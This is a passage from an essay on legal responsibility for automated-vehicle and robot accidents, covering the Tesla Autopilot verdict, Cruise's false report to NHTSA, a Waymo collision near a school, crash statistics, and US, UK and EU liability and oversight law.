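In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million and that McGee had settled separately. Insurance Journal reported in February 2026 that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict.

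Tesla maintained after the trial that McGee alone caused the injuries. Business groups support its appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say the jury faulted the car for lacking a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They argue that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that making companies pay for leaving them out will discourage companies from adding any safety technology.

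Their objection to the braking feature has some merit, because a car that brakes for hazards that aren't there may cause a crash behind it. Uber delayed its car's braking for a similar reason. Their objection to restricting where drivers can use the steering feature is weaker, because Tesla had already told drivers in its manual which roads the feature was meant for.

The business groups also say McGee overrode every safety feature. This claim goes further than the pre-trial record, in which both sides accepted that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree but disagreed about the emergency braking. An override was clearer in a fatal Texas crash, where the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

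The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported. The compensation was about $43 million, so the limit would be about $129 million. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, so the case has not yet settled how far a maker must protect people from a customer who trusts its product too much.

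### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A hit-and-run driver had struck her as she crossed against a red light and knocked her into the robotaxi's path, according to Local News Matters (2024). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the rule was safe only if the car could tell that nobody was underneath it.

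Cruise also owed regulators an accurate account. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the crash on a video call with NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but technical trouble stopped that part from playing. The written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

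The charge concerned the false report, not the woman's injuries. Cruise admitted the charge in a three-year agreement that postponed prosecution. It paid a $500,000 fine and had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. California had already suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, as Fortune (2024) reported. Passengers cannot inspect a robotaxi's software, so they depend on regulators who can, and regulators depend on what the company tells them.

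### Santa Monica, 2026

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

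NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at that hour. Waymo's comparison does not settle this because it covers only how quickly a driver would have reacted once the child appeared. A careful driver who saw the double-parked cars and the other children might already have been going more slowly. Kuipers made the same point about the driver who slows down when a ball rolls into the street. Even if the robotaxi reacted better than a person would have, it may still have been going faster than it should have a few seconds earlier.

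### Crashes per mile

These records show in detail how control failed on four occasions, but estimating how often it fails also requires a count of the miles driven without a crash. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. It does not give the total mileage needed to calculate a rate. It does say that the fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. A rate of one death in that distance would be alarming but unfair, because it counts only the route where the death happened.

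In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars without a person at the wheel. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. The result comes from the company itself and depends on its choice of human benchmark, but the difference is large. The distance is too short to compare deaths, because US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about 0.7 in 56.7 million. The figures also apply only to Waymo's cars on the roads where they run, and home robots have no comparable record.

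### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When such a system fails, responsibility may fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what it did. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

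The Tempe crash looks like a clear example. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. No court convicted anyone for removing the second operator, switching off Volvo's automatic braking or not watching the recordings.

But Elish's description fits her only in part, because she had enough control to prevent the death. She could see the road, she had a brake pedal, and she chose to play a television programme on her phone. Still, she had no realistic prospect of staying alert through dozens of uneventful trips, with no colleague beside her and nobody checking. It seems fair to blame her for using the phone, but it is much less fair that she alone faced criminal punishment for a system of supervision that other people had designed badly.

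In Key Largo, the driver had even more control, since he was pressing the accelerator himself. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the responsibility but still held Tesla liable, and only Tesla had to pay punitive damages. If the jury had accepted Tesla's argument that he was the sole cause, the outcome would have been closer to the one Elish warns about, though even then he would have deserved much of the blame.

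The two driverless cases had no supervisor at the wheel to blame. In San Francisco, the hit-and-run driver was partly to blame, but the company was blamed for the dragging. Taking the human out of the car removes one possible scapegoat, but remote operators could become the next. If one employee were watching forty home robots and one of them gave a man a double dose, the employee would be the easiest person to blame, even though they might have had only three seconds to look at the right screen.

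### Why a robot is not a legal agent

A home robot that collects a prescription for a woman is not her agent in law, even though it acts as one in the everyday sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One agrees that the other will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. A robot is not a legal person and cannot give that agreement. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

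A human agent owes loyalty and care to the person she acts for. If a pharmacy's human courier carelessly gives pills to the wrong man, the pharmacy is normally liable as the courier's employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A robot cannot be careless in the legal sense, so if one made the same mistake, the man's family would have to show that a person or company was careless or that the robot was defective.

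Legal duties fall on the people who make, sell and operate a robot. The maker must design it safely and warn of its dangers, the seller must keep to the contract, and the operator must take reasonable care. Courts can decide cases involving robots without settling whether a robot can have an obligation, because they need somebody who can pay damages, change the design or go to prison.

### What a buyer is entitled to expect

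Florida uses two tests for product liability, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Low expectations can therefore help the manufacturer under the first test. If everybody expected home robots to mix up similar packets, a robot that did so might pass it, and the family would have to rely on the second.

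The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) uses a more openly normative test. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is *entitled* to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older products remain under the 1985 directive.

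The new directive counts software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a maker that still controls the product through updates can be liable for defects that arise later. For example, a faulty update could make a robot dangerous a year after a family bought it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, so that an injured person does not have to explain why a neural network selected the wrong box.

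The directive also treats shared fault differently than the Florida jury did. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. Under that rule, a bystander in Dillon Angulo's position could claim all his compensation from the maker, not just a third of it. He would still have to prove that the car was defective, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

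### Duties fixed in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibilities before a journey begins, whereas liability rules settle who pays after an accident. Under the Act, a company must take on the role of "authorised self-driving entity" for a car and be responsible for how the car drives. A person in the car who could take the controls is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but still has duties such as keeping the car insured. If the car signals the user to take over, it must allow enough time, and it must handle the situation safely if the user does not respond. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car.

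Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can step in at once. Autopilot needed such monitoring, so a driver like McGee would get no immunity. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. Another offence, close to what Cruise did, is to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information.

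The Act's safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the safety of the average driver, and under it the Santa Monica car's speed would be as relevant as its reaction time. Most of the Act is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from 2026.

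For other mobile robots in Europe, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). It covers machines such as warehouse and farm robots, while many household appliances and nearly all road vehicles fall under other laws. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, the maker must provide a way to watch it remotely, stop it, and restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts about present or imminent danger. An alert a fifth of a second before an impact would be unlikely to meet this requirement. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

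The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which can include AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. Makers must design each system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act leaves most road vehicles to separate vehicle rules.

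As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a robot maker's deadline may be later than the original one.

The operator in Tempe would have met much of the oversight standard. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits, and had full authority to take the wheel. A company could meet those requirements and still let a supervisor work alone at night with a phone, as she did. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring its operators' attention in real time.
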